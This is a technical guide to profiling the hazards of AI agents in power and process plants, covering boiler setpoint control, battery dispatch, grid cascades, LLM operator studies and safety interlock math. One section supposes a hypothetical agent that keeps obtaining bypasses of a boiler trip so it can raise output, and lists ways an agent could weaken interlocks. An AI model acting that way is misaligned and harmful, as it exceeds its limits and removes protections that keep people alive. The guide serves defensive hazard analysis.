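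Yokogawa's engineers first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated how reliable they were. They then connected the agents to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. They brought the agents in over three phases, optimising one section after another until the agents controlled the core of the process. The companies report 10 to 15% less use of amine and steam, about 5% less electricity, steadier operation and far less manual intervention. These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

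The savings are good evidence that the agents can run the process economically, but not much evidence that they can run it safely. The announcement doesn't report how often the existing safety functions had to act, how close the process came to its limits, or how the agents behaved when a sensor failed. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a year without accidents was due to the agents or to the safety functions underneath them.

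Two of the reported gains are also ambiguous. Using less amine saves money, but too little leaves poisonous hydrogen sulphide in the gas, so some of the saving might come from running closer to that point. Less manual intervention may mean that the agents rarely need correcting, but it may also mean that operators get less practice at taking over. Yokogawa describes this sort of AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", and anyone writing a hazard entry would need to know what that extent is.

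The phased introduction is still worth copying, because it lets engineers find problems in one section while people and conventional controllers keep running the rest.

### Language models as plant operators

Function A could also use a language model, or take its targets from one. An early hardware test gives some idea of how that might go wrong. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had language-model agents try to hold the average temperature of two small heaters on a laboratory rig at a target while a fan constantly cooled one of them. One agent proposed a power level for each heater, others checked the proposal, and further agents revised it if it failed.

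On the real rig, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary PID controller. The gap was wider on a simulated copy of the rig, where GPT-3.5 had an average error of 0.62 degrees and the PID controller 0.21. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did worse than GPT-3.5 in the simulation, with an average error of 0.82 degrees.

Some of the mistakes were errors in elementary physics. In one case the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and in another it ignored heat losses. In one comparison, its temperature forecast for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high.

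The delays matter more for a hazard profile, because the much better models that have replaced these still take time to answer. Decisions on the real rig took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. On the simulated copy, which the researchers paused while the model worked, the average was 12 seconds. They attribute the difference to the real rig changing while the agents reconsidered a rejected proposal. The heaters stayed on and the temperatures moved, so the new readings conflicted with what the agents expected and led to more revisions. If function A needed 34 seconds instead of the assumed 20, it would be too slow for the total-loss case even with no operator involved.

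The strongest test so far has a much better result. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, put reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for decades. The models could change setpoints within limits, switch on protective control loops that engineers had built beforehand, run prepared procedures such as a staged production cut, do nothing, or shut the plant down, but they could not move valves. A program checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for some kinds of action, against a simulation of the next six hours.

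Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise each time. Basic control alone kept the plant within its limits in 24 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet-5, set to reason at length, did so in all 39. It did so again in all 39 when Alhazmi repeated the runs with the checking program switched off, so its success didn't depend on that program catching its errors.

A fixed table of rules did as well as the language model, so this result is not a strong case for giving a language model control. The table only reacted to alarms, but the protective loops were already available and disabled, so switching them on was enough to save the plant. The reasoning model was better at diagnosis. It identified the cause at some point in all 15 dangerous runs, while the table did so in 2. A diagnosis would be useful to an operator who has to repair something, and perhaps in emergencies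 that no prepared loop covers, which the study did not include.

Three trips occurred in 156 runs across four model set-ups. In one, Sonnet-5 on a lower reasoning setting mistook a feed imbalance for a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 drained a vessel by intervening in a disturbance that would have corrected itself. In the third, GLM-5.2 reached the right diagnosis, abandoned it for a wrong one and overfilled a vessel. In the two GLM-5.2 failures, the harm built up through a series of actions that were each acceptable on their own. This matters for function A, whose authority consists of fixed limits. An agent that may move a setpoint by 10 mm at a time can still move it by 100 mm in ten steps, so the site also needs a limit on the total change over a period such as an hour.

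The models also made changes in 42 of the 60 runs where the right answer was to leave the plant alone. Only one of these interventions led to a trip, but each disturbed the plant for no benefit.

Two features of the test limit how far it applies to a boiler. Alhazmi allowed 3 minutes between a decision and its effect and at least 15 minutes between calls to the model. That suits a plant where trouble takes hours to develop, but a boiler drum could lose all its feedwater in a fraction of the time between calls. The test also included no faulty sensors, so it doesn't show how these models would respond to a reading like the one at Texas City.

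*OperAItor* does include a false sensor, the reactor pressure reading described earlier, among its 20 fault scenarios. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With an agent whose actions went through some form of check, three of the four language models Vyas and Mercangöz tried cut this to between 5 and 8. The improvement is more impressive because the models were small. However, the researchers froze the simulated plant while each model was deciding, so the results show whether a model can find a good action but not whether it would find one in time.

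In four scenarios, all involving lost cooling at the top of the column, the plant would have stopped within about 9 to 13 minutes whichever single action the agent took from those available. A more intelligent agent would not help in such cases, so the entry for this kind of hazard has to rely on other safeguards.

With Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when there was no check on the model's proposals. Fixed rules reduced this to 7, but having a second call to the same model review each proposal raised it to 15. A reviewer built on the same model may well share its mistakes, so a profile's writers shouldn't list one as an independent safeguard. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) recommend that an external validator, either formal rules or a simulation, check every proposal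 before it reaches the equipment. They also treat delay as a constraint on where such agents can be used.

### When a security response reaches the process

An agent can disturb a process even if it has no control job. A recent research system for responding to cyberattacks, the only job for which NIST's concept note mentions agents, shows how. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to defend a small software imitation of a plant, with three supervisory computers and two PLCs that each controlled a water tank.

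Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic. It uses these to estimate how far an intruder has got, then either waits or resets one supervisory computer, one tank process, or all of them. A reset reboots the target, replaces its passwords and changes its network address. Le and Stadler acknowledge that a reset can temporarily interrupt operations.

The agent learned when to do this from a table of penalties. It loses 10 points for each period that a tank process is tampered with, and 3 points for resetting one. A simple rule comparing these penalties would reset a tank process once the probability of tampering passed 30%, since 0.3 × 10 = 3. At that threshold, seven in ten resets would interrupt a process that was running normally. The trained agent also accounts for later periods, so its threshold may differ, but it depends on the same penalties.

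The larger problem is that the table leaves out water levels. In the model, a tank is either normal or corrupted, so resetting it carries the same 3-point penalty whether it is half full or about to overflow. Le and Stadler say they have not yet considered operational safety and plan to add safety constraints later.

The method worked well as a defence against intruders, and its best version did nearly as well as an agent that could see everything the attacker did. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that this version's estimates relied on a built-in description of how the attacker behaves. Real attackers may not match that description.

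At the example site, such an agent might reboot the controller that holds the drum level. Suppose the controller takes 60 seconds to restart. If the feedwater valve stays where it was, a boiler at steady load will probably keep running normally. If the valve closes when it loses its signal, the drum reaches the low-level trip just as the controller comes back. The outcome depends on a valve setting that the people who configure security software may have no reason to know. None of the site's five functions can currently reboot the controller. If the owner buys a product that can, it becomes a sixth function with its own path to the process, and process engineers have to help write its entry.

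### The entry for function A

The entry below covers the lowered drum-level setpoint, and all its details are assumed. Function A will need other entries, such as one for start-up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | A: adjusting boiler setpoints (reinforcement learning) |
| Path to the process | Agent → distributed control system → drum-level controller → feedwater valve. No person approves the change. |
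| Plant state | Normal running at full load, with only one feedwater pump available |
| Unsafe action | The agent lowers the drum-level setpoint, in one move or in several small ones. Likely causes: a maintenance record that wrongly lists the standby pump as ready; a level reading that is old or has drifted; a plant condition missing from the training data. |
| Consequence | If the remaining pump slows or stops, the drum runs low and the boiler tubes overheat. They may burst and injure people nearby. The station loses up to 400 MW of output. |
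| Time to harm | Measured to the low-level trip. From the normal level: 5 min at a 20% feedwater shortfall, 1 min at total loss. With the setpoint lowered by 1 tonne of water: 4 min and 48 s. |
| Safeguards | Independent: a rule in the control system that blocks a lower setpoint at full load unless the standby pump's own switchgear shows it ready.<br>Independent: a limit in the control system on the total setpoint change per hour. It slows the error but does not prevent it.<br>Independent only if it has its own level sensors: the low-level trip that cuts off the fuel.<br>Not independent: an operator responding to the low-level alarm, which uses the same level sensor as the agent. Too slow in any case for a total loss.<br>Not available in this plant state: automatic start of the standby pump. |

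## Recording grid reliability hazards

A mistake by function A would mostly damage the power station itself. Function B decides when the site's battery charges and discharges. The battery shares a network with every power station and customer for hundreds of kilometres around, so a bad decision by function B can contribute to a power cut in a distant city.

### What frequency and voltage show

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators and batteries must always supply as much power as customers are using. Most large generators are heavy machines that rotate in step, producing alternating current at a frequency of 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When a power station fails, the other machines keep supplying its customers for a few seconds from the energy of their own rotation, which slows them down and lowers the frequency. If customers suddenly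 use less power, the machines speed up and the frequency rises. Frequency therefore shows whether supply matches demand, and it is nearly the same everywhere on the grid.

Voltage is more local than frequency. It depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the nearby voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long line carrying little power supplies reactive power, so voltages tend to rise when lines are lightly loaded. The frequency can be normal while the voltage in one region is high enough to make generators disconnect.

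### How quickly the frequency falls

One formula gives the initial rate of change after a sudden loss of generation:

df/dt = f0 · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

- df/dt is the rate at which the frequency falls, in hertz per second.
- f0 is the normal frequency.
- ΔP is the generation lost.
- S is the combined rated power of the rotating machines still connected.
- H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which those machines could deliver their rated power from their rotation alone.

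If a 50 Hz grid with S = 30 GW and H = 4 s loses 2.2 GW of supply, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 2.2 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.46 Hz per second.

The figures are assumed, but they are close to a real case. In early slides on the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute put the lost generation at 2.2 GW over 20 seconds (EPRI, 2025). Spain and Portugal were together using about 31.5 GW, judging by the losses Digital Substation reports. The formula treats the whole loss as instantaneous, so it overstates the speed of that event. But H may have been lower than 4. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says only that its system had more than the recommended 2 seconds that day, and at H = 2 the frequency would fall twice as fast.

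In Continental Europe, automatic relays start disconnecting customers when the frequency falls to 49 Hz. At 0.46 Hz per second, it reaches that level in 2.2 seconds if nothing responds. The language-model agents in the heater test took 34 seconds on average to decide, and the boiler operator needed 3 minutes to approve a proposal. Both are too slow to help decide whether a battery injects power after a sudden loss, how much it injects, or when it stops.

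A fixed rule in the battery's power converter can make all three decisions using the converter's own frequency reading. For example, engineers might set the battery to give full power at 49.8 Hz and proportionally less above that, so that it supplies 50 MW at 49.9 Hz. A small reinforcement-learning policy could also run fast enough, but it could improve little on such a simple rule. An agent or a person has time to make the slower decisions, such as how much charge to hold in reserve and what to sell in the next hour.

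### The N-1 rule and cascades

Grid operators prepare for sudden losses with the N-1 rule. A grid with N elements in service must stay within its limits after losing any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a generator.

Suppose three parallel lines supply a city, and each can carry 400 MW (all figures assumed). If the city needs 700 MW from outside, the grid can lose a line, because the other two will carry 350 MW each. If the city needs 900 MW, each line carries 300 MW, which is still within its limit, but losing one would put 450 MW on each of the others. Overloaded lines heat up and sag, and eventually one touches a tree or its protective relay disconnects it, leaving the last line to carry all 900 MW.

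Function B could cause this without breaking any of its own limits. If the grid operator expects a 100 MW battery inside the city to discharge and the agent charges it instead, the lines have to bring in 200 MW more. The city's imports rise from 700 MW to 900 MW, and the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 was a cascade of this kind. It left about 50 million people without power, and AI had no part in it. According to the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 2:14 p.m., and the operators didn't know. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The first line was carrying 44% of its rated limit when it disconnected, the second 88% and the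 third 93%.

Neighbouring operators phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff had no alarms and did not grasp how serious it was. The regional coordinator's software, which might have given a second view, was also down for much of the afternoon. At 4:06 p.m. another important line overloaded and disconnected, and the failure spread across eight states and Ontario within about seven minutes.

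The Task Force found that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line went out would probably have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had an hour after the first line loss to do this, which was enough time for a person or a language model. An AI assistant that read the state of the lines separately from the failed alarm software might therefore have helped a great deal. But an assistant that replaced the alarm list would have been a hazard, because if it stopped working, the operators would again have seen no alarms. A site with a tool like function C should therefore have a separate device that raises an alarm whenever the tool stops sending a regular signal.

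### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 developed much faster, and again AI was not the cause. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises their conclusion that many factors combined, including oscillations, weak voltage control, rapid cuts in output and generators that disconnected.

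POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how, shortly after noon, operators in Spain and France damped two episodes of oscillation by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised voltages. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. These plants were running at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. If such plants absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW (an assumed ratio), a 500 MW cut removes 100 units of absorption while the voltage is already rising.

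The high voltage then made generators disconnect. Each disconnection removed more absorption and raised the voltage further. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing, and POWER Magazine.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
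| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected |

The Spanish operators had shunt reactors, large coils that staff connect by hand, which could have absorbed more reactive power. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff could not connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. At the speeds given above, the grid would have collapsed while an operator was still reading a proposal, and a language model might have finished one answer, based on outdated grid conditions. Voltage control at this speed has to be automatic, and the panel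 recommended automating the reactors.

Automatic load shedding started as designed, but it was meant mainly for falling frequency. Disconnecting customers helps with a shortage of power, but it also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe either, so a profile that covered only the frequency formula would have missed the voltage hazard.

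A review trigger could also miss the hazard by requiring it to last too long. A chapter of the panel's report, reposted on a blog as *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), notes that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds. The European scale for grid incidents records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. A site that used the same threshold for its review trigger would have recorded no violation on the day of the blackout.

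The same physics applies to the example site's battery. A converter has a limited total capacity R, which it divides between ordinary power P and reactive power Q:

P² + Q² ≤ R²

With R at 100, a battery discharging at 80 MW can absorb 60 units of reactive power. At 100 MW it can absorb none. If engineers reward function B only for the energy it sells, it will probably learn to run at full power when prices are high, leaving no capacity to control voltage. The speed of its output changes also matters. ENTSO-E found that rapid setpoint changes at some Spanish generators altered their output about as fast as turning equipment on or off would have, and the voltage changed with it.

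### Thirty batteries acting at once

One 100 MW battery can't affect a large grid much. But suppose thirty companies each own one, and all of them run the same dispatch software and receive the same price signal. When the price turns negative, every agent decides to charge. If the batteries were idle, demand jumps by 3,000 MW within a second or so. If they were discharging at full power, the swing is 6,000 MW.

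Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden imbalance of 3,000 MW, which the EU's guideline on transmission system operation (Regulation 2017/1485) calls the reference incident. The thirty idle batteries would use up all of it, and the discharging ones would need twice as much. Because the grid is so large, the frequency would fall slowly at first, by about 0.06 Hz per second for a 3,000 MW jump, assuming S is 300 GW and H is 4 s. If Spain and Portugal were cut off from their neighbours, the same jump on a 30 GW system would lower the frequency by 0.63 Hz per second, and the relays would begin disconnecting customers after 1.6 seconds.

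Simultaneous action by agents needs its own entry. An N-1 study is unlikely to reveal this hazard because such a study removes one line or generator at a time, and a fleet of batteries with thirty owners isn't on its list of contingencies. The hazard can arise even when no equipment has failed and every agent has stayed within its own 100 MW limit.

Shared software also means that the batteries' errors can't be treated as independent. If each battery had a one in a thousand chance of switching wrongly in a given hour, and the errors were independent, the chance of all thirty doing so together would be 1 in 10⁹⁰. If the error is in the shared software or the price feed, the chance of all thirty switching wrongly could be one in a thousand. Even agents from different developers could learn to switch at about the same price if they trained on the same market history for similar rewards.

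Large groups of machines already change their power at the same time without any AI. EPRI noticed a sudden frequency change of about 0.05 Hz at exactly 12:30 on the day of the Iberian blackout, and suggested the start of a market interval as one possible cause. In a 2026 note sponsored by the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, EPRI also links schedule changes at the top of the hour to past oscillations. The sponsors own many of the generators involved, so they have an interest in explanations that blame the market. But Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the independent panel raised a similar concern, warning that power plants, storage and consumers can all change their power abruptly, for example after prices turn negative.

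The clearest example is from July 2024, when about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in northern Virginia left the grid after a faulty line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. According to an incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, many of the sites had backup systems that counted dips and switched to their own power after the third within a minute. Each system did what its owner wanted, but because they followed much the same rule, the grid lost as much demand as a large city uses.

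In April 2026 NERC circulated a draft of its highest level of alert, which tells grid companies to change how they model, monitor and control large computing loads (NERC, 2026). It issued the alert that spring, after seeing such loads drop or oscillate within seconds. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC also wants a new category of regulated company, the "Computational Load Entity", with mandatory standards. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November NERC and PJM, a grid operator in the eastern US, each sent proposals on these loads to the federal energy regulator.

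Sometimes the batteries should act together. When the grid frequency falls, all thirty should discharge, and they can do so safely if each responds in proportion to the drop in frequency it measures. If they all switched on at 49.9 Hz instead, they would supply nothing at 49.91 Hz and 3,000 MW at 49.89 Hz. The frequency might then jump back above the threshold, they would all switch off, and the cycle could repeat. Prices and schedules are riskier signals than frequency because they may have little to do with what the grid needs at that second.

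The simplest remedy is to limit how fast a battery may change its output for commercial reasons. At an assumed limit of 10 MW a minute, thirty batteries together move 300 MW a minute, which gives other generators time to adjust. The owner loses some revenue at each price change. Random delays of a few minutes would also spread out the switching. The limit must not apply to automatic frequency response, or the battery would respond too slowly when the grid needs it most.

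### AI in the control room

NERC published a white paper in 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations. It treats the technology as support for control room operators, who still make the decisions.

Grid operators have mostly described their plans for AI in similar terms. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations that help staff decide faster. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM cautioned that the potential "will not be fully realized overnight". California's grid operator has tried using agents to review planned outages. Researchers at PNNL, a US government laboratory testing AI tools with Amazon, want to support human oversight without overwhelming operators with information.

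The tools are nevertheless moving from providing information towards taking action. EPRI (2026) has built aLLarMa, which lets an operator ask a language model about grid alarms in plain English. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the model and says this design eliminates hallucinations. The separation should stop the model from inventing an alarm record, but the model could still explain a real record incorrectly. This year's version also suggests basic actions, which moves it from the read level to the advise level. A control room that approved the earlier version should review the tool's entry, even though the tool still can't operate a breaker.

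EPRI has only just begun an effort to assess such changes consistently. Its two-year project, *SAFERai.power*, aims to write a risk framework for AI in the electric sector, with stronger safeguards as a system gains autonomy and permission to change things. NERC, PJM and the Midwestern grid operator MISO are among more than 25 founding members, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. EPRI recognises that actions in one control area can spread through connected operations and markets, which is the hazard in function B. But it doesn't plan to release the full toolkit until 2028, so a site installing an agent now will have to do its own analysis.

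### An overloaded charging feeder

An AI tool can also affect the grid from outside the main control room. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation (ISA), illustrates this with a fictional case. At an electricity distribution company, Jim runs a system that coordinates customers' generators and electric-car chargers. An AI assistant advises him to set a charging station's limit based on a machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, the chargers draw more than the local feeder line can carry, and the feeder disconnects.

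For example, if the feeder can carry 10 MW and other customers are forecast to use 5 MW, Jim allows the chargers 5 MW. If the other customers actually use 7 MW, the total is 12 MW, which is 2 MW more than the feeder can carry.

Another operator sees the overload on the SCADA system but not its cause, because the charging limit is in Jim's system. Service returns after Jim cuts the charging by hand and the SCADA operator reroutes power. The briefing's remedy is to connect the two systems so that software continuously compares the charging limits with live feeder readings.

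Jim's approval did not help, because Jim could check the advice only against the forecast. A profile's writers could also miss this path if they traced only commands that pass through SCADA. The case is invented, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it is plausible. The same thing could happen at the example site if function B relied on a forecast of how much power the local lines could take.

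### What the CIP-002 classes miss

North American grid companies already have to sort their control systems by importance. NERC's CIP-002 standard covers computer systems whose failure or misuse could disturb the bulk grid within 15 minutes, and puts them into three classes. In simplified form:

| Impact class | Main systems in it |
|---|---|
| High | Systems at the control centres that run large parts of the grid |
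| Medium | Systems that could disrupt 1,500 MW or more at one power plant; control centres for 1,500 MW or more of generation; systems at the most important substations |
| Low | Everything else on the bulk grid |

The classes determine which security rules apply, and the ISA briefing also uses them to set limits on AI autonomy. A post on Energy Central points out that NERC's security standards neither endorse nor prohibit AI, because NERC wrote almost all of them before generative AI became important.

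If the example site were in North America, its 500 MW of gas and battery capacity would put it in the low class. Each of the thirty batteries would also be in the low class, although together they could move twice the 1,500 MW at which a single plant is classed as medium. A company that ran all thirty from one control centre would meet the medium threshold, but thirty companies that license the same software would not, because CIP-002 classifies systems by site and control centre, regardless of who wrote the code. The ISA briefing notes that such regulations typically bind owners and operators but not the companies that sell them equipment, so the software supplier is usually not covered either.

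Smaller devices mostly fall outside the standard. In Spain, rooftop solar systems smaller than 1 MW added to the cascade when they disconnected, and POWER Magazine reports that grid operators mostly could not see or control them.

Regulators have started to pay more attention to low-impact systems. MRO (2026), one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, lists a March 2026 federal rule on baseline cybersecurity for them. The rule should make it harder for an intruder to take over many small sites at once. It won't prevent thirty properly secured agents from reacting to the same price, so the owner of each battery has to ask the supplier how many others run the same software and which signals they act on.

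### The entry for function B

The entry below covers simultaneous switching. All its details are assumed. Function B will need other entries, such as one for failing to respond when the frequency falls.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | B: dispatching the battery (reinforcement learning) |
| Path to the process | Agent → battery controller → power converters → grid. No person approves the change. |
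| Plant state | Normal running. The hazard is worse when the grid has just lost a line or its voltage is already high, which the agent may not know. |
| Unsafe action | The agent switches the battery from idle or full discharge to full charge within seconds, at the same moment as 29 other batteries. Likely causes: the same software and price signal; a faulty update sent to every site; a wrong forecast that all the agents share; a reward that counts revenue but not the effect on the grid. |
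| Consequence | Alone, a swing of up to 200 MW, which a large grid should absorb. With the other 29, a swing of 3,000 to 6,000 MW, which could use up Continental Europe's fast reserves or exceed them. Automatic power cuts, unstable voltage and possibly a blackout. The site's own 400 MW gas unit may disconnect too. |
| Time to harm | Measured to the first automatic power cuts after a 3,000 MW jump in demand, if no reserves respond: 1.6 s on an isolated 30 GW grid, 16 s on a 300 GW grid. A runaway voltage rise could take about a minute. |
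| Safeguards | Independent, if the agent cannot alter it: a limit in the battery controller of 10 MW a minute on commercial changes. A full swing then takes 20 min.<br>Independent: frequency and voltage response in the converters, which uses their own measurements and overrides the agent. It needs spare converter capacity and charge.<br>Independent but incomplete: the grid's reserves and automatic load shedding. Load shedding did not stop the voltage-driven collapse of 2025.<br>Not independent: a stop command from the software supplier, if it travels through the same service as the faulty update.<br>Too slow: approval by an operator.<br>Outside the site's control: speed limits on the other 29 batteries. |

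## Recording hazards to safety interlocks

Functions A and B can start an accident, but an automatic device will usually stop it before anyone gets hurt. Function C could help disable that device. It sorts alarms and drafts requests to bypass interlocks. If a supervisor signs the wrong request, the boiler will have less protection than its designers intended.

### What a safety instrumented system does

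A plant's most important interlocks run in a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and valves. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) explains that an SIS carries out one or more safety functions, each with three parts. Input elements take a measurement, a logic solver determines whether action is needed, and final elements such as shutdown valves perform that action.

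The high-pressure trip on the example site's boiler is one such function. If the turbine suddenly stops taking steam while the burners keep firing, the pressure in the drum climbs. When it passes a limit, the SIS shuts the fuel valves. If that fails, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at a higher pressure to let steam out. The pressure climbs by 0.5 bar a second, reaching the trip limit (5 bar above normal) after 10 seconds and the relief valve's setting (10 bar above normal) after 20 seconds. At 60 bar above normal, after 2 minutes, the boiler may burst. All these figures are assumed.

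The SIS is separate from the ordinary control system because failures of ordinary control often create the need for a trip. If the burner controller and the trip shared a pressure transmitter that stuck at a normal reading, the controller would keep firing the burner and the trip would detect no problem. Engineers also often change the ordinary control system, to save fuel or to add something like function A, and any of those changes could affect a trip that shared its equipment.

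Faults in an SIS are also harder to notice. Operators soon notice a broken level controller because the level goes wrong, but a trip may not be needed for ten years, and a valve that has seized in the meantime looks the same as one that works.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers describe how dependable a safety function is by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, divide this scale into four safety integrity levels (SILs). These bands apply to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year:

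| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The level applies to the whole function. The failure probabilities of its three parts roughly add up, so a very reliable logic solver can't make up for a fuel valve that sticks.

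Much of the probability comes from hidden faults, which technicians find by proof testing, meaning that they make the function act, or simulate a demand, to see whether it works. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ and the tests are a time τ apart, the average probability of failure is about:

λ × τ / 2

The formula divides by 2 because a fault that arises at a random moment goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average. At an assumed rate of 0.01 faults a year and one test a year, the high-pressure trip has a probability of failure of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. To qualify for SIL 2, the trip must also meet the standards' rules for how engineers design and check it, which get stricter at each level.

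### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a way to estimate whether a plant has enough protection against a particular accident. The analysts estimate how often the initiating event happens, then multiply by the probability of failure of each independent safeguard, or layer. Suppose the turbine stops taking steam in this dangerous way once in ten years, the trip fails 0.005 of the time and the relief valve fails 0.01 of the time:

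0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000005

The boiler would burst about 5 times in a million years of operation. If the owner accepts up to 10, the protection is sufficient. Each factor is a rough estimate, so comparing two such results is more reliable than relying on either one alone.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and IEC 61511 limits how much an owner may claim for layers that share equipment. According to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, an owner may count up to two layers in the ordinary control system, or only one if that system started the event. Function A has two safeguards in the control system: a rule that blocks a lower setpoint and a limit on the total change per hour. Because function A works through the control system, it is sensible to treat its mistakes as failures of that system. The site can then count only one safeguard in a LOPA, though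 it can keep both.

### What a bypass does to the risk

While the trip is in bypass it can't act, so its probability of failure is 1. If it spends 1% of the year that way, about 88 hours, its effective probability of failure is:

0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01495

This is about 0.015, three times the original figure. The risk of a burst also triples, to 15 in a million a year, which exceeds the owner's limit. The trip drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The site could bypass the trip for only about 44 hours a year before exceeding the owner's limit and losing the SIL 2 rating. A test of the trip would not reveal any of this, because the trip would still work as designed.

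This calculation also assumes that bypasses and dangerous events are unrelated, so that 1% of the events occur during a bypass. Function C could link the two. Suppose the control system's pressure transmitter slowly drifts low. The controller responds by increasing the firing rate, and the true pressure settles 3 bar above normal. The SIS's separate transmitter correctly shows the higher pressure. Function C detects the mismatch, misidentifies the SIS transmitter as the faulty one, and drafts a request to bypass the trip while a technician recalibrates that transmitter. If the request is approved, the same fault that brought the boiler closer to its pressure limit will also have caused the trip to be bypassed.

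If an agent's mistakes caused 10% of dangerous events to happen during a bypass, the risk would be 21 times the original. The risk is even higher if the agent itself causes the events. Suppose the owner gives one agent two jobs, raising the boiler's output and drafting bypass requests. The trip keeps interrupting the agent's attempts to raise output, so the agent obtains a bypass and tries again. The trip is then out of service every time the agent causes a dangerous event, so the analysis can't give it any credit for reducing the risk.

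| Situation (all figures assumed) | Trip's effective probability of failure | Bursts per million years | Compared with no bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 0.005 | 5 | 1 |
| Bypass 1% of the time, unrelated to events | 0.015 | 15 | 3 times |
| 10% of events fall during a bypass | 0.105 | 105 | 21 times |
| Every event falls during a bypass | 1 | 1,000 | 200 times |

In the third row the trip no longer meets even SIL 1. In the last row only the relief valve is left. The table assumes one event every ten years, but an agent that keeps pushing the boiler towards its limit would probably cause more. With one event a year and the trip in bypass, the boiler would burst about once a century.

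### Other ways an agent can weaken an interlock

CISA lists "safety-process bypasses" as a significant risk of using AI in operational technology. An agent can also weaken an interlock in several ways without changing its logic. The examples are hypothetical.

| What the agent does | Example at the site | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a bypass | C mistakes a working transmitter for a faulty one | The trip doesn't act |
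| Proposes a new trip limit | C suggests raising the limit from 5 to 8 bar above normal to avoid needless shutdowns | The trip acts after 16 seconds instead of 10, only 4 seconds before the relief valve opens |
| Suppresses an alarm | C ranks a high-pressure alarm below forty others | The operator finds out too late |
| Supplies shared sensor data | A calculates a "corrected" pressure, and engineers feed it to both the burner controller and the trip | One wrong number raises the pressure and hides the rise from the trip |
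| Postpones a proof test | E moves the yearly test to the following year | The trip's probability of failure doubles to 0.01, the boundary of SIL 1 |

The proposal for a new trip limit may be the most persuasive of these, because the agent could support it with real data. If genuine demands come once in ten years on average, a five-year record has about a 61% chance of containing none. Every shutdown in a record without genuine demands was needless, so the trip appears to cost money and prevent nothing. A reviewer would need to know that the record is too short to show the trip's benefit.

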